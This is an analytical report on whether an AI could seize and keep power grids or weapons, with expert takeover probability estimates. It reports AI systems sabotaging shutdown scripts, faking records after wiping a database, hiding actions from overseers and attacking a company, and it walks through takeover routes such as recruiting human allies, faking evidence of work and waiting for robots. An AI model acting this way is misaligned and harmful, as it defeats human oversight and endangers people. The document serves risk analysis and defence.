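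In its defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, the US Congress declared it national policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear use. This covers an AI that launches without permission, but it sets no standard for the warnings and options that reach the president before a decision.

The US–China statement has the same gap, since it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American, British and French promises also cover actions critical to "informing" that decision, which ought to include an AI that sorts warnings or drafts options. But the Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to apply or enforce the principle. A president who spent six minutes choosing from an AI-written list could plausibly claim to have kept the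 promise. None of these commitments sets a minimum time for deciding or restrains AI-guided conventional strikes on an enemy's nuclear forces.

Other governments can do little to press for more. On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons used a UN conference to call on the nuclear powers to keep their arsenals under human control, Lederer (2026) reports in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

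## Would an AI need robots and factories to keep what it took?

An AI could probably hold a physical system for some time without robots, as long as people kept doing the work that the system and the AI need. It would need robots and factories of its own only if those people died, left or refused. No AI could last long without those people today, because the world's robots are too few and need too much human help.

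### What keeps an AI running

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, and it can act only while chips in a data centre are running it. The chips need constant electricity and cooling. If the grid fails, a large data centre can typically run on diesel generators for a day or two before someone has to deliver more fuel.

Hardware also breaks. Meta reported that during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, unexpected faults stopped the work 419 times, roughly once every three hours. Faults would disrupt an AI less once it was trained and running, because a failed chip stops only the copies that use it. But if nobody replaced failed chips, the AI would have fewer working ones every month.

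Making new chips is harder still. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine has about 100,000 parts. Chip factories also rely on mines, chemical plants, ports and a steady power supply, all of which employ people.

A seizure that wrecked the economy would therefore wreck the AI too. RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, ran into this problem in a May 2025 report on whether AI could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team looked at nuclear war, disease and climate change, and asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, but could not rule out extinction through disease or climate change.

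They concluded that an AI would need all four of the following:

1. the aim of causing human extinction;
2. control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. a way to keep itself running once nobody is left to maintain it;
4. enough skill at persuasion or deception to win people's help and stay hidden.

The third requirement is the hardest to meet with current technology. If a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down", according to the report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

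Seizing a grid is easier than causing human extinction. An AI that wanted to keep the grid would have no reason to kill the engineers who maintain it, so it might be able to rely on persuasion and do without the third ability. An AI trying to cause extinction would need both persuasion and the third ability, because eventually there would be nobody left to persuade.

### Could an AI keep people working?

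The best-known argument that AIs could overcome their dependence on people is *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a Cold Takes essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky asks who would win if AIs attacked, leaving aside whether they would. He assumes that each AI is only about as capable as a skilled person working from a computer, so the danger in his argument comes from the number of AIs.

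He supposes that training such a system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough to run 300 million copies for a year. They would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population and outnumber the American armed forces, reserves included, by more than 100 to one. They could also earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each computer.

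By the same figures, these AIs would depend heavily on industry. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second and uses up to 700 watts. At that rate, 300 million copies would need 30 million chips and 21 gigawatts, roughly the output of 20 large nuclear reactors. Even with newer, more efficient chips, a population of that size would be very hard to hide or supply, though Karnofsky suggests that a huge population of AIs could fit in a fairly small space, perhaps underground. A group of 10,000 copies, the largest hidden group Cotra imagines, would need only about 1,000 chips and 0.7 megawatts.

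Karnofsky argues that the AIs would get people to help them. They could recruit allies through deception, threats, or sincere promises to treat them well once the AIs were in charge. These allies would rent servers and buy property for an "AI headquarters", which the authorities would find hard to recognise because people would officially own it. Alternatively, the AIs could stay on their developer's computers and fake evidence that they were doing their jobs.

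The simplest way for an AI to get human workers is to pay them. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply by the Existential Risk Observatory, suggests that an AI could steal from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire whoever it needed. This could work for a small group of technicians. But wages are worth something only while shops and banks are open, so the AI would have to keep the economy going. It would therefore have a reason to prefer a quiet seizure, like the hypothetical case in which an AI locks operators out of a control room for two years and keeps the power on.

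Deception would also work best while the seizure was still secret. A data-centre technician replaces a part because it is on a list of jobs, and may never learn which customer uses the machine. The AI would only need workers like this to believe that nothing unusual was happening. Once the seizure became public, the AI would lose this advantage and might have to resort to threats.

The Existential Risk Observatory argues that threats can work without mass killing. It cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, before the Netherlands surrendered. The example shows that an invader can take a country without killing most of its people. But the German army was already in the Netherlands, and afterwards it had soldiers and police to enforce its orders. An AI with no forces of its own would need people to guard its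 workers, and would have to keep those guards loyal. Frightened engineers can also work slowly or make mistakes on purpose, and an AI that depended on their expertise might struggle to detect this.

An AI could plausibly keep people working for it for months or years, especially if they did not know what they were working for. But its position would remain insecure, because the people maintaining its hardware could stop doing so or deliberately cut its power.

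### Waiting until machines can maintain machines

An AI could escape this dependence on human industry by waiting until ordinary robots can run power stations, mines and chip factories and also build more robots. Some writers on AI takeover have imagined a faster route, in which a superintelligent system invents microscopic machines that copy themselves, which might free it within weeks. Relying on ordinary robots would take much longer, and everyone could see it happening.

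Karnofsky expects companies to spread AI through the economy because it is profitable, and thinks AIs may end up operating large numbers of robots. People might not object, because the robots would look like successful products, and an AI with its own aims might do nothing suspicious until there were enough of them. Karnofsky also suggests that AIs could help people unknowingly manufacture robots with hidden back doors.

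The last few steps of this process matter most. Robots that made 99% of their own parts would still depend on people if people made the chips. Human companies choose chipmaking methods to keep costs down rather than to make production simple enough for robots, so an AI might accept older or slower methods. It could then need fewer things, but it is hard to know how many fewer because nobody has tried to run a chip industry without people.

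Waiting is also risky for the AI. Its developer might replace it within months, and a rival system with different aims might act first. An AI with a ten-year plan would have to stay hidden for ten years or pass its aims on to its successors, as in Cotra's path to a takeover. Faster progress in robotics would reduce these risks by shortening the wait.

### The robots of 2026

Factories have far more robots than any other workplace. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026) that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, bringing the total in use to five million. Most are mechanical arms that weld, lift or paint in one place, and they cannot walk over to a broken machine and repair it.

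These robots still work alongside many people. According to the IFR's *Press Releases* (2026), the world's manufacturers have 152 robots per 10,000 employees, or one for every 66. South Korea, the most automated country, has about one for every nine.

Humanoid robots matter more to this argument because they might eventually use the tools, stairs and control panels that people use now. Nobody knows exactly how many there are. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites one estimate of 19,100 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports that a Chinese industry group counted more than 40,000 from China alone but did not disclose its method. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) cites the market researcher IDC's figure of nearly 25,000,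 up 432% in a year.

Few of these robots do ordinary jobs. IDC found that about 69% went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* puts the share going to entertainment, research and the production of training data at more than 60%. But a third firm, Smart Analytics Global, classed over 70% of shipments as industrial or commercial, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. The firms may be using different categories, since a robot that dances in a shopping centre could count as either entertainment or commercial.

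There is more agreement about how much the robots can do alone. In LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), the robotics federation says that most uses of humanoids remain specialised and often need a remote human operator. Some of the most advanced work takes place on trial production lines, where teams of robots from the Chinese company UBTECH have sorted, assembled and inspected parts, which is far simpler than repairing a power station.

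None of these counts shows how many robots accept updates or commands over the internet. Remotely operated robots must accept commands from elsewhere, though in some cases only from the same building. Robot security can be poor. In September 2025, researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that let a nearby attacker take complete control of several robots made by Unitree, one of the two largest humanoid makers. One compromised robot could infect others within wireless range. Unitree said it was releasing fixes.

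An AI might therefore be able to capture thousands of robots at once, but it would still be limited by what those robots can do. The roughly 5,500 humanoids that Unitree shipped in 2025 could not keep a data centre running, even under an AI's control.

### How long would it take to build enough?

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 50,000 capable robots today and that an AI would need 10 million to manage without people. The number of robots would have to double about 7.6 times, since log₂(10,000,000 / 50,000) ≈ 7.6. That would take about 7.6 years if it doubled once a year, or 3.8 years if it doubled twice a year.

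CGTN's *IDC report* (2026) puts humanoid shipments in 2025 at around 18,000. Adding the 25,000 from the first half of 2026 gives a real starting point of about 43,000, close to the invented figure. A stricter count would include only full-size humanoids, those taller than 140 centimetres. The robotics federation says buyers took about 7,000 of these in 2025.

| Starting number | Doublings to reach 10 million | Years at one doubling a year | Years at two doublings a year |
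|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (invented) | 7.6 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| 43,000 humanoids of all sizes, 2025 to mid-2026 (IDC) | 7.9 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| 7,000 full-size humanoids, 2025 (robotics federation) | 10.5 | 10.5 | 5.2 |

The starting number of robots matters less than how fast their number grows. If it doubles every year, starting with a sixth as many robots adds less than three years to the wait, whereas doubling twice as often halves the wait.

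Forecasts suggest that annual shipments of humanoid robots will double closer to once a year than twice. In April, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicted that shipments would grow nearly 95% a year and exceed 510,000 in 2030. By the autumn, IDC had raised its 2030 forecast to more than 750,000. If shipments grew by the same percentage each year, from 18,000 in 2025 to 750,000 in 2030, and every robot kept working, there would be about 1.4 million humanoids at the end of 2030. At the same growth rate, the total would pass 10 million in 2033.

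Growth could be faster. An increase of 432% in a year is about 2.4 doublings, but industries often grow quickly when they are tiny and slow down when they need more factories, parts and customers. The number of industrial robots, which is already large, rose by 9% in 2025. At that rate, it would double in about eight years.

Ten million robots might also be too few. A robot that worked 160 hours a week could work as many hours as four people, so 10 million of them could replace 40 million workers at best. That is less than 1% of the roughly five billion people of working age. That many robots might be enough to maintain some data centres and power stations for years using spare parts, but probably not to run every industry that supplies them.

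The calculation also assumes that every robot is capable, which most of the 43,000 are not. Better software could change that faster than factories can add robots. People operate robots remotely through a computer, so an AI that learned to do this equally well could operate every robot of the same model. But software cannot fix a weak hand or a worn joint. The robotics federation lists reliable handling of objects among the problems that humanoids still have to solve, and a robot that drops one cable in ten would be a poor replacement for a technician.

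## Could people detect a seizure and take the systems back?

People could probably take back a power grid or water system within hours or days if they knew an AI had seized it, could cut its outside connections, and could still run the equipment by hand. It would take much longer if the AI had hidden what it was doing, or if the people in charge depended on the AI too much to turn it off.

### When switching it off works

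The usual reply to warnings about AI takeover is that someone could switch the AI off. That is a good answer when the AI runs at one known site, and a better one if no copies exist elsewhere and the equipment can run without AI. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes RAND's Michael Vermeer on a local cut-off: "You literally unplug a cable." A utility whose dispatchers still practise planning by hand could disconnect the hypothetical grid scheduler in a minute and lose only some efficiency.

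Disconnecting a power cable is also more dependable than asking a model to stop. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 initial trials so that it could finish its task. Clearer instructions reduced the sabotage but did not eliminate it in every model. The models could change the script because it was a file they had access to, but they had no such access to a power cable.

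Taking the systems back is much harder if the AI has copies at many sites. If it has 50 hidden copies and investigators have a 95% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding them all is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Any surviving copy could attack the same systems again or move on to other targets.

Even a single known site can be hard to shut down if its owner won't cooperate. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) imagine a medium-sized firm that adapts a licensed model for hacking and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and gives the firm false records of its activity. The model's original developer has no control over this version. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut off the agent's electricity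 quickly, and that officials would probably have to go through the courts.

Cutting off the local grid might not stop the AI. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Nearby homes would lose power at once, but the data centre's diesel might last a day or two.

People may also know how to shut an AI down but decide not to because they depend on it. Vermeer told Hall that companies have weak incentives to use a kill switch, since they would lose business during a shutdown. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the same argument about data centres that earn revenue. OpenAI did withdraw its research model after the July attacks, but that model had no paying customers. A utility would face a harder choice if turning off the AI meant a blackout.

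Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that chips could stop working unless they received a regular message from the authorities, perhaps every minute. The authorities would then not need to send a stop order to every copy of an AI, but the method would work only on chips with the feature built in. If those chips were helping to run a power grid, a lost message could also cause a blackout.

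### Noticing that something is wrong

These switches help only if someone knows there is a reason to use them, and OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose borrowing a method called indications and warning, which American intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. Analysts list what an enemy would probably do before attacking, then look for evidence of it. They call each behaviour they watch for an "indicator" and each documented case of it an "indication".

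They propose seven indicators for AI:

| Indicator | Behaviour | Example of a sign |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing other aims while appearing aligned | Missing or invented accounts of its reasoning |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight | Different behaviour towards people who are easier to influence |
| Deception | Causing people to believe something false | Different answers in tests and in real use |
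| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Hidden errors |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Seeking access, tools or human help beyond its limits | Unusual requests for permissions |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal it learned wrongly in training | Good results in training but harmful ones in new situations |
| Drift | Gradually becoming less aligned during use | Changes to the model that nobody recorded |

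A utility could watch its grid scheduler for unauthorised resource acquisition. Staff would first list everything the scheduler needs, such as weather forecasts, the state of each power station and permission to send out a daily plan. A separate computer that the scheduler can't alter would record the scheduler's connections and requests. If the scheduler requested access to the switches at a substation, staff would check whether an engineer had changed its job. If nobody had, the request would be a sign of unauthorised resource acquisition. Staff could then block the access, plan by hand while they investigated, and tell other utilities using the same model.

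A false explanation from the scheduler would also be an indicator of deception. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use combinations of such indicators to set a warning level from 0 to 5. Two indicators in one system can justify level 3, and three in one case can justify level 4. Level 5 means control has fundamentally failed and corrective measures don't work.

The levels are hard to apply to the attack on Hugging Face. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests, and the attack began in a test. But it also involved concealment and harm to a real company, which both appear under level 4. The framework, published five months before the attack, takes no position on which level the world had reached. It also warns that a system may already be in wide use by level 4, and that an AI could act too quickly for people to contain it.

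For infrastructure, a bigger weakness is that all seven indicators concern an AI's misbehaviour. A scheduler that worked perfectly while the people who could take over from it retired might trigger none of them. A utility would also need to track whether its staff can still do the work, for example by recording how long they can run the grid without AI.

Detecting a seizure would also require evidence that doesn't come from the AI. In 2025, a coding agent wiped a company's database, then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely said that nobody could restore the data, which delayed the recovery. Even good independent evidence may not be enough. Before the North American blackout of August 2003, an Ohio utility's alarm software failed without giving any warning. Outsiders phoned the control room about signs of trouble, but for more than an hour its operators did not understand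 how serious the problem was, even though no AI was trying to mislead them.

### Who would declare an emergency?

Once someone noticed a seizure, it might be unclear who should act. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear threshold for when losing control of an AI should trigger an emergency response. Governments had no common way to analyse such an event, and AI companies had not agreed on when to escalate one.

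RAND recommends that developers write escalation procedures, rehearse them and prepare ways to contain a system quickly. It says governments should agree on a definition and criteria for detection, consider making companies report incidents, protect whistleblowers and track computing resources. It also recommends that developers, government departments and public AI safety institutes coordinate across borders. These preparations are sensible, but they leave open who would have the final say during a crisis.

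The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Homeland Security secretary could order a company to restrict or shut down its AI. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime. Congress has not passed the bill. It would normally apply only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, so it would probably miss the medium-sized firm in Colgan's example. It also excludes incidents within "structured testing", so people could dispute whether it covers an attack like July's.

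Officials who order an AI system shut down may not control the switch. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, point out that different incidents need different switches, and that the AI's developer may not own them. Officials would have to find the source of the incident, choose the least disruptive way to stop it, reach whoever could do so, and check that it had worked. Stopping an escaped agent might require several companies to act together.

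Some preparation has begun. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI's responders must now pause suspicious activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a good rule for an emergency because responders who are still unsure must pause the activity rather than delay. In September 2025, China issued a guide to emergencies involving generative AI services, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). A year later, however, the British government rejected calls for a kill switch, as Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*.

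Exercises have exposed similar gaps. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, people playing senior American officials had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue agents and badly needed to know who or what was responsible. A government that mistook the AI for a foreign army might retaliate against the wrong target. Participants in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* wanted governments to agree on thresholds and communication channels beforehand.

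### Last resorts for a worldwide AI

If an AI had spread around the world, local switches might not be enough. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three kinds of response that the United States might be able to launch alone at short notice. He assumed an extreme case where the AI threatened people everywhere and could keep running without human maintenance, though today's robots could not maintain it.

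| Option | Expected effect | Damage to society | Vermeer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, to create electromagnetic pulses | Might destroy electronics or cut their power | Enormous, with a risk of nuclear war | Probably not viable |
| Stopping traffic between the largest networks | Most of the internet becomes unreachable | Severe harm to finance, public safety and industry | Very difficult, and a capable AI might find other routes |
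| Shutting down the internet's main address directory | Most website names stop working after about a day | Similar | Easier, but an AI could use numerical addresses |
| Disconnecting major exchanges and undersea cables | Much less capacity between regions | Similar, and slow to organise | Would slow traffic but probably not halt it |
| Self-copying programs that use up computing power | Leaves less for the AI | Less destructive, but the programs might spread out of control | Speculative |
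| "Hunter/killer" AI that finds and deletes the rogue AI | Might remove it completely | Less destructive, but people might lose control of the hunter | Relatively promising, but speculative |

Even a response as drastic as using electromagnetic pulses to disable an AI's hardware can fail. Vermeer estimates that one nuclear explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. At its peak, the pulse could put 500 volts across a one-centimetre wire, enough to destroy some components. But a metal-sided building without windows would reduce the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may be well shielded. The explosions would also look like a first strike to other nuclear powers.

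Shutting down the internet would at least avoid that danger. The United States has some leverage over the address directory, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are headquartered there. But the directory exists mainly for people's convenience, so losing it could hurt the defenders more than the AI. The defenders would also have to organise the hunt for the AI without the internet.

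A hunter/killer AI would do less damage and could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to scavenge for computing power. But a hunter with enough freedom to win could become another system that people can't control. Vermeer concludes that none of the existing options is likely to be reliable, which makes prevention and advance coordination more important. His study deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, but he thinks these would probably be better wherever people can identify the targets.

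### Running and restarting a grid by hand

To recover its equipment, a utility could disconnect its control room from outside networks, send crews to substations and pass instructions by radio or telephone. Crews did much the same after the 2015 attack in Ukraine. Some industrial controllers also have a physical key that blocks remote changes to their programs, but the controllers may still carry out harmful commands that those programs allow.

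Running a grid by hand is slow and takes many people. If a region had 300 substations and needed two people at each for three shifts a day, it would need at least 1,800 trained staff. Many utilities have automated these sites so that they don't need staff there. A grid could run by hand for a while, with less precise control and perhaps planned power cuts, but the utility would need to restore trustworthy computers before its crews wore out.

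If the whole grid had gone dark, operators would need a "black start". Most large power stations need outside electricity to start their pumps and fans, so operators begin with a few that can start alone, often hydroelectric dams or gas turbines started by batteries or diesel engines. These send power to larger stations, and operators reconnect customers in small groups so that demand doesn't exceed supply. They then match the timing of the alternating current in the restored areas before joining them.

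Real blackouts give an idea of how long this takes:

| Blackout | People affected | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| North-eastern United States and Ontario, August 2003 | About 50 million | New York City in 29 hours; some areas took up to four days |
| Italy, September 2003 | About 56 million | About 18 hours |
| South Australia, September 2016 | About 850,000 customers | Most within eight hours; the last took nearly two weeks because storms had damaged power lines |
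| Puerto Rico, after Hurricane Maria in September 2017 | About 1.5 million customers | About 11 months for the last customers |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Nearly 60 million | Main networks back in about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain |

How quickly power returns depends much more on the condition of the equipment than on the number of people without power. Nearly 60 million people in Spain and Portugal got electricity back within a day because the network was mostly intact. Recovery took longer in Puerto Rico, which had far fewer customers, because the hurricane had wrecked its lines. Large transformers are especially hard to replace quickly, since manufacturers build them to order and delivery can take two to four years. Utilities keep some spares and share others, but a spare may not fit every site.

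Recovering from a seizure would probably take longer, because no opponent was trying to prevent these recoveries. Spain also received power from France and Morocco, which could not have helped if the AI had seized their grids too. Even without an opponent, backup plans can fail. In South Australia, neither of the two generators under contract to restart the grid worked as planned, and operators relied on a power line from the neighbouring state of Victoria. Many mobile masts have only a few hours of battery power, so utilities need radios that work without the public network, and regular practice using them.

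Restoring power would not necessarily remove the AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* separates containment, which stops an AI from acting, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. It warns that an AI could leave dormant copies on other devices and return when people relax their precautions. A utility would have to rebuild its control computers from clean backups kept offline, and test them before reconnecting them. If it reconnected the old computers to save time, it might lose control of the grid again.

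The same paper argues that backup supplies of food, medicine and power would make leaders more willing to order a shutdown, because fewer people would suffer from it. These supplies might also discourage an AI from attempting a seizure, since it would be less sure of keeping the systems it took.

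## How likely is a seizure, taking all the steps together?

Nobody can give a reliable probability that an AI will seize infrastructure or weapons. Several prominent safety researchers have estimated the chance of larger catastrophes, such as human extinction, at 10% to 50%. Other experts think such figures are worthless. The two groups disagree mainly about how soon AI will become far more capable than it is today, and how much that would help it against human institutions.

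### Multiplying obstacles or counting routes

Skeptics often list the obstacles to a seizure and point out that an AI would have to get past all of them, as Steckler does for armed forces. Suppose a seizure takes five steps. The AI has to seek control, escape its developer's monitoring, reach the physical system, run it, and keep it while people fight back. If each step has a 30% chance of success and the steps are independent, the chance of all five succeeding is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%.

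The steps are unlikely to be independent. An AI that could fool its developer's monitors would probably also be good at getting into a utility, so success at one step makes success at the next more likely. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone builds a very capable AI, which makes each step 90% likely, and that otherwise each step is 15% likely. The overall chance of each step is still 30%, because 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.3. But the chance of all five is 0.2 × 0.9⁵ + 0.8 × 0.15⁵, or about 12%, which is nearly 50 times higher than if the steps were independent.

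This calculation assumes that the same cause drives every step, including motive, but greater skill may not make an AI more likely to want control. If the probability of motive stays at 30% however capable the AI is, the estimate falls to about 4%.

People who are more worried tend to count routes, since an AI needs only one that works. If there are ten independent routes and each has a 1% chance of succeeding from start to finish, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Assuming independence makes the danger look larger here, because one good defence, such as crews who can run a grid by hand, might block several routes at once. If all ten routes succeed or fail together, the chance is only 1%.

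An AI could gain control because people delegated it, by breaking in, or by persuading someone, but in every case it would also need a motive and the ability to keep control. If the motive, each of the three routes, and keeping control each have an independent 30% chance, the chance of a seizure is 0.3 × (1 − 0.7³) × 0.3, or about 6%. Having three routes instead of one more than doubles the AI's chance of gaining control, but doesn't improve its chance of keeping it. These inputs are invented, and reasonable-looking choices have produced answers from 0.24% to 12%.

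In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He multiplied six probabilities (65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%), each conditional on the earlier steps having happened, so he did not have to assume independence. The result was about 5%, and he raised it to more than 10% the following year. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five figures would have raised the original result to 12%, and few people could say with confidence that a guess of 40% should not have been 50%.

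### An AI that has to weigh failure

Carlsmith has since proposed a framework for deciding when an AI would have reason to attempt a takeover. The AI would have to be able to make plans and carry them out. It would also have to care about results in the world over a long enough period to take power and use it. An AI that wants only to deliver a coffee in the next five minutes gains nothing from a month-long takeover. Finally, the AI would have to expect a better result from attempting a takeover than from behaving well.

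That last condition depends on how much the AI would gain from success, how well it could do without taking over, how much it dislikes acts such as lying or killing, how bad failure would be for it, and how likely it is to succeed. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk, made by Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, mostly skips these trade-offs. It assumes an AI so capable that it could easily take over by many different routes. Such an AI would have little reason to worry about failure, and if its training had given it a strong aversion to one route, it could choose another.

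The argument changes when the AI has only a few routes and might fail on each of them. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0, and the best it can achieve by behaving well at 50. It should try only if its chance of success is above 50%. If it also dislikes the deception a takeover requires enough to subtract 10 from the value of trying, it needs a chance above 60%. But if it expects its developer to replace it next month, so that behaving well is worth only 5, any chance above 15% would be enough, even with the same dislike of deception.

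Developers can therefore deter an AI without giving it perfect values. They can block some of its routes, make failure more likely, or make good behaviour more rewarding. With few routes available, even a rough aversion to deception might rule out most of them. These measures deter the AI less as it becomes more capable, because its chance of success rises. Greater ability can therefore give it a reason to act, which is one reason to prefer the 12% calculation to the 4% one.

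The framework assumes that the AI judges its chances fairly well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not, since they took large risks to fool a check that OpenAI's test did not include. An AI that misjudges its chances might attempt a seizure that a better planner would reject. Such an attempt would be more likely to fail, but it could still do a lot of damage. Carlsmith also notes that a takeover need not begin as a deliberate attempt to take over. An AI might first seek only a little more freedom or computing power, as some of the July agents did when they collected credentials for possible later use.

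### Irving's coin flip

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for TIME, Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, then became chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. He is now chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit that studies how to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

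He thinks an AI could kill everyone with just four kinds of skill, which *Media Monitor* (2026) lists:

- hacking, to take over computer systems and move between them;
- persuasion, to get people to act for it;
- hiding its thoughts from people, which Irving says is increasingly common in the most capable models;
- planning and coordination between agents, to multiply what they can do.

Irving says these skills are very close to those AI companies deliberately train for. Recent incidents support him more on some skills than on others. The July agents hacked well and coordinated in large numbers, though clumsily, and some tampered with the records of their own actions. The evidence on persuasion is thinner. When an agent in the British tests tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project, the maintainer refused to approve its code.

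His list leaves out one of RAND's requirements, a way for the AI to keep itself running once people are gone. This does not refute him, because an AI could kill everyone without surviving itself, but an AI that planned well enough to succeed would presumably foresee the problem. The four skills are closer to enough for a seizure that leaves people alive, though the AI would still have to know how to run whatever it had seized.

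Irving uses his 50% estimate to show that several basic disputes about AI remain open, and he does not claim that it is precise. He expects these disputes to stay open until it is too late to change course. Survival depends on AI's abilities, its motives and what people do, and he thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. He therefore wants a pause in AI development now.

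Irving told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, in an interview recorded in June 2026, why he expects no answer in time. All the available evidence comes from models that are still worse than people in important ways. Irving expects a "phase shift" when models become better than the people supervising them, and experiments on weaker models may not predict what happens then. He recalled a DeepMind model that had learned to answer factual questions without being racist. After the team also trained it on poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. A developer who sees a failure like that can fix it and try again, but a serious failure by a superintelligent system might be permanent.

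Irving told Reed that superintelligence could arrive in two or three years but might take 10 to 20. If he is right about the phase shift, good behaviour by today's models is weak evidence that later ones will be safe, and bad behaviour is weaker evidence of disaster than it would otherwise be. This reasoning supports being very unsure, and a figure of 50% is one way to express that.

### What the published figures measure

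Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". In the same post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He also said that "the risk from present models is low", according to the radio station Gaydio. He worries about superintelligence that emerges when AI builds smarter versions of itself. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, adds the condition "without proper safeguards", which does not appear in the words Axios quotes.

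Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback and joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board in September, has estimated the chance of an AI takeover instead. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he means that AI systems with their own goals "call the shots" on Earth, and a person trying to stop them would be as helpless as one trying to stop the American military. He thinks many people might well die in a takeover, but his definition doesn't require any deaths.

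Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he put the chance near 50% over three years if AI companies fail to take proactive steps. In a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he also gave a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. This last figure covers only what AI might be able to do, and such an AI might never try it.

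| Person | Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving | Smarter-than-human AI leads to everyone's death | No date for the deaths; actions in the next 2 to 10 years decide | About 50% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years, to September 2036 | More than 10% |
| Christiano | AI takeover, whether or not people die | One year, to November 2027 | About 10% |
| Christiano | AI takeover, if companies take no proactive steps | Three years, to November 2029 | Near 50% |
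| Christiano | AI *able* to overthrow the government exists, if nothing slows development | One year, to November 2027 | 1 in 3 |

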